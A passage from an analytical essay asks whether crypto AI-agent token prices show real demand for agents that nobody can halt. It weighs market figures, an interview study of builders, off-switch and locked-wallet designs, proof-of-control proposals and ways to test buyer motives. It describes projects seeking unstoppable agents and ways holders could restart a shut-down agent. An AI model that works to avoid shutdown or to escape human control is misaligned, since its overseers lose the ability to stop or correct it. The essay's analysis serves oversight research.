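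None of the four agent projects that drew the most attention on 2 January 2025, by CoinGecko's ranking, offered buyers proof that an agent could resist being switched off. The largest share of attention, 17.3 percent, went to aixbt, followed by ai16z, Virtuals and Fartcoin. People ran aixbt from a dashboard and traded on behalf of ai16z. Virtuals was a launch platform, and Fartcoin had no agent of its own.

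Projects that used or promised secure hardware attracted much less money. Three related tokens add up to about $740 million, less than 5 percent of CoinGecko's total for the end of 2024, counting Freysa's FAI at its high, Spore in its first week and $TEE, the unofficial TEE_HEE token, soon after its launch. FAI also reached its high a month before onchainlu described the design that was supposed to lock the developers out.

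This comparison is rough because other agents may have used TEEs without becoming well known, and a token can do badly for many reasons. But if demand for unstoppable AI had been driving the market, tokens from the projects that tried hardest to provide it should have done better than a token based on a joke about flatulence.

### What builders told researchers

Hu and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence about motives. They interviewed 13 people who had deployed decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and asked what had first drawn them to the field, what they expected, and what they would do if something went wrong. They also transcribed eight public recordings from the Agentic Ethereum 2025 summit, where the speakers included Vitalik Buterin and Shaw Walters, and two others that study participants recommended.

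One researcher sorted the material into themes, and the others reviewed the work. The team concluded that trust was the main motive for deploying these agents. Some participants trusted machines more than people, including a developer who said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Others trusted the technology, including a developer who had put an agent in a TEE and said this was the only way to assure depositors that nobody would hijack it. A third group distrusted any system controlled by one company.

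This finding fits the wish for protection from founders much better than a wish for AI that nobody can stop. The participants feared a person who could cheat, and they wanted hardware or code to rule that out. Some also wanted continuity. The creator of the social app said that people come and go but an agent can keep carrying out a policy, so no one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction.

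The study has limits, most of which Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They recruited some participants through other participants, which tends to bring in people with similar views. They studied mainly developers and industry pioneers, so the results describe builders rather than token buyers. Five of the 13 participants worked for companies that provide decentralised hosting or hardware. These companies profit if customers believe an agent needs special hosting to be trustworthy.

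The study's evidence about buyers is therefore second-hand, and the accounts conflict. One participant thought buyers wanted protection from dumping, and another thought they were playing a game. Each could be right about some buyers. Thirteen interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, and the researchers did not set out to measure that.

### A locked wallet and an off switch

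Suppose Magpie, the joke-telling agent, looks after $10,000 for its followers. Its operator could be able to take the money or not, and somebody could be able to halt the program or not. These are separate choices, which gives four possible designs:

| | Someone can halt Magpie | Nobody can halt Magpie |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator can take the money** | An ordinary agent | The followers have neither protection |
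| **The operator cannot take the money** | A locked wallet with an off switch | The agent that promoters call unstoppable |

Fear of theft gives a follower a reason to prefer the bottom row but not the right-hand column, and it may be a reason to avoid that column. Suppose the followers have $10,000 in Magpie and a swindler tricks it into sending away $500 an hour. They still have $9,000 if somebody halts it after two hours, but they have nothing after twenty hours if nobody can halt it.

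The kill-switch dilemma still applies, because whoever holds the switch could misuse it. A cautious follower might therefore want several people to share it, or might give it up if nobody trustworthy could hold it. But giving up the switch to guard against theft is different from wanting an agent that nobody can stop.

Some of the field's builders seem to agree. The developer who called self-sovereignty the next level after autonomy also helped build Spore.fun's kill switch. His company let customers choose whether a single key, a group of signers or a vote controlled an agent's updates. In his recorded talk, Buterin described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Another speaker presented "AI politicians" that would help hand out public funds under human direction.

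*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey, reports that most agents that transact on blockchains have preset limits, such as a maximum spend or a list of approved actions. Operators who wanted their agents free of all restraint would be unlikely to add such limits, even though the limits are not off switches. The third step of the argument therefore fails even for many of the people who build and run these agents.

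### A few committed builders may be enough

Someone worried about unstoppable agents can reply that public demand hardly matters, because a single team is enough to release one. At $50 a day, Andreessen's gift of $50,000 would keep an agent running for 1,000 days, and a wealthy supporter could pay for dozens of agents. Moloch Research, the group behind Navir, says openly that it wants an agent nobody can stop, and it has been testing Navir on Akash's network of independent hosts since June 2025.

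This reply is partly right, because the number of people who want something is a bad guide to the danger when a few of them can produce it. But the money is then no longer evidence, since the risk would be the same if agent tokens had never been worth anything. The reply also depends on a small group being able to succeed, while Moloch Research described Navir as still in development, and money alone doesn't end an agent's dependence on its suppliers.

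Speculators can also help such a group without sharing its aims. Wu reports that Chutes, a network that sells AI computing, pays its providers 20 to 40 times as much in newly issued tokens as it earns from customers. The value of those tokens depends on people being willing to buy and hold them. These buyers may only want a profit, but they are subsidising computing that an agent could use if large companies refused to serve it. The subsidy would shrink if the tokens lost value.

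Token holders may also resist a shutdown for financial reasons. If Magpie's memecoin were worth $50 million and regulators wanted to turn the agent off because it was promoting a fraud, thousands of holders would stand to lose money. Some would campaign against the decision, pay for a new server or help restart the agent elsewhere, to protect their savings rather than an AI's right to exist. A speculative market could therefore create opposition to shutting down an agent even if hardly anyone had wanted an unstoppable one at the start.

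Some builders of crypto AI agents have said plainly that they see the ability to unplug a machine as a defect to fix, and they have published their methods. Alarm about their intentions is therefore justified. The alarmed view also holds that a $10 billion industry is commercialising rogue AI while people who work on AI safety ignore it because they despise crypto. Fraud in much of crypto is not a good reason to dismiss the builders' work, because secure hardware works the same way whoever uses it.

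The $10 billion figure is the weakest part of the case for alarm. It was the market value of tokens that mostly belonged to agents people could switch off, and some of the tokens had no agent. People who are alarmed also get much of their picture from promoters, who described agents as free of human control while people were making the agents' trades and repairing them. Tests of whether models can copy themselves to new machines are better evidence of how close an unstoppable agent is than token prices are.

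### Selling control

In 2026 some people in crypto began offering the same tools to control AI agents rather than make them unstoppable. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the Advanced AI Society, a group led by Tricia Wang that wants to build "proof of control" for AI agents. Under its proposal, an agent would have to prove that it had permission for an action, and would be unable to falsify its own logs. The system would rely partly on distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which are both already used in crypto.

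Wang argues that people cannot approve every action once agents make trillions of transactions, so machines will have to check other machines. The public now has to trust either the AI companies or outside evaluators such as METR. Roberts presents the idea as a response to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, is hosting the first version of the group's standard.

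The methods can serve either purpose because they enforce whatever rule somebody chooses. A TEE can keep a developer from changing an agent or keep an agent from changing its own spending limit. A proof can show that no human touched a wallet or that a human authorised a payment. Allen and colleagues support the second use in general terms. They expect that filters on a model's inputs and outputs will not be enough as agents gain access to more systems, and that verified programs can give assurances that filters cannot.

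They also explain why a blockchain record is not enough by itself. It can show that somebody registered a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true. An agent's log could contain the wrong name for the model that approved a payment, unless a TEE or a cryptographic proof confirms which model ran. A permitted action can also be harmful. Proof of control works only if the other side checks for it, since an agent without permission could still deal with anyone who doesn't check.

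This change of message is some evidence about demand, because sellers tend to offer what they think customers want. Roberts also reports that the trading app Robinhood has introduced agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which its 29 million customers can use to trade stocks and crypto. That figure is the number of people who have access to the agents, not the number who use them, so it isn't a good comparison with a count of wallets. Still, Robinhood remains in charge of the app and evidently didn't think that would put customers off.

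The Advanced AI Society may be following fashion as much as the promoters of 2024 were. Its members include well-known crypto figures who would benefit if AI companies adopted crypto's tools, as Roberts acknowledges, though some of its advisers come from outside crypto, including the security expert Bruce Schneier. The standard has a respectable host, but nobody has yet paid for it as a product, so it is no better a measure of demand than an agent's promotional website.

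### Observations that would separate the motives

The four versions of Magpie suggest a test. Researchers could compare the tokens of many agents and estimate

ln *V* = *a* + *b* · *L* + *c* · *U* + (other factors)

Here *V* is a token's market value. *L* is 1 if the developer cannot take the agent's money and 0 otherwise, and *U* is 1 if nobody can halt the agent and 0 otherwise. The other factors would include the agent's age, its number of followers and the state of the memecoin market. A positive *b* would mean that buyers pay more when the developer cannot take the agent's money, and a positive *c* would mean that they pay more when nobody can halt the agent.

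Suppose an ordinary Magpie's token is worth $100,000. With a locked wallet and a public off switch it is worth $130,000, and with a locked wallet and no switch it is worth $125,000. Buyers would then be paying 30 percent more for protection from the operator, and about 4 percent less when the switch is removed. Prices would be evidence of demand for AI that cannot be shut down only if buyers paid clearly more for a locked-wallet Magpie without the switch than for one with it.

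Real data would be harder to interpret. Skilled teams may be more likely to use TEEs, and their tokens might be worth more anyway. Buyers may not check an attestation, so researchers would have to find out what they believed as well as what was true. A premium could even come from speculators who don't care about the switch but expect the next buyer to. Other observations would help to deal with these problems:

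| Motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Speculation | Buyers hold for hours or days, and the price follows other memecoins |
| Entertainment | People keep paying small sums with no chance of resale |
| Protection from founders | A premium for a locked wallet, with or without an off switch |
| Resistance to censorship | A premium for agents that don't depend on one host or platform |
| Belief in AI independence | A premium for having no off switch, and gifts to agents that have no token |

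A sudden change in one agent would be a clearer test than a comparison of many agents. If a developer gave up the off switch and changed nothing else, researchers could compare the token's price before and after with that of similar tokens. They would have to allow for movements in the whole market. In the week when agent tokens lost 43.5 percent of their value, Fartcoin lost 42 percent, so if an agent had announced a new off switch that week and its token had fallen by 42 percent, the fall would not have shown that the switch affected the price.

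The published market totals can't be used to calculate these premiums, because CoinGecko and Cookie.fun count agents together whether or not they run in a TEE or have an off switch. Hu and colleagues did not ask buyers to choose between versions of an agent. Wu writes that the data needed to assess the combination of AI and blockchains as a whole barely exist, and lists the amount of agent activity among the things that still need independent measurement.

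Spending on hosting can partly substitute for token prices as a measure of demand, since people who pay for hosting can't resell it to a later enthusiast. By Wu's figures, Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, when agent tokens were worth billions. Even if all of that money had come from agents, it would have paid for only about 220 of them for the whole quarter, at $50 a day each. Agents could also rent machines from Phala and other networks, so Akash's revenue doesn't cover the whole market, but it is tiny compared with the value of the tokens.

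Operators' choices are another clue. The TEE machine that Jin and colleagues tested costs about $1,700 a year. If buyers would pay even 1 percent more for a token whose developer is locked out, a token worth $1 million would gain $10,000 in value, several times the cost of the machine. Yet the ElizaOS documentation says most agents don't need a TEE. Operators may have avoided the hardware because they wanted to keep the keys, because it was difficult to set up, or because they saw no sign that buyers would pay for it.
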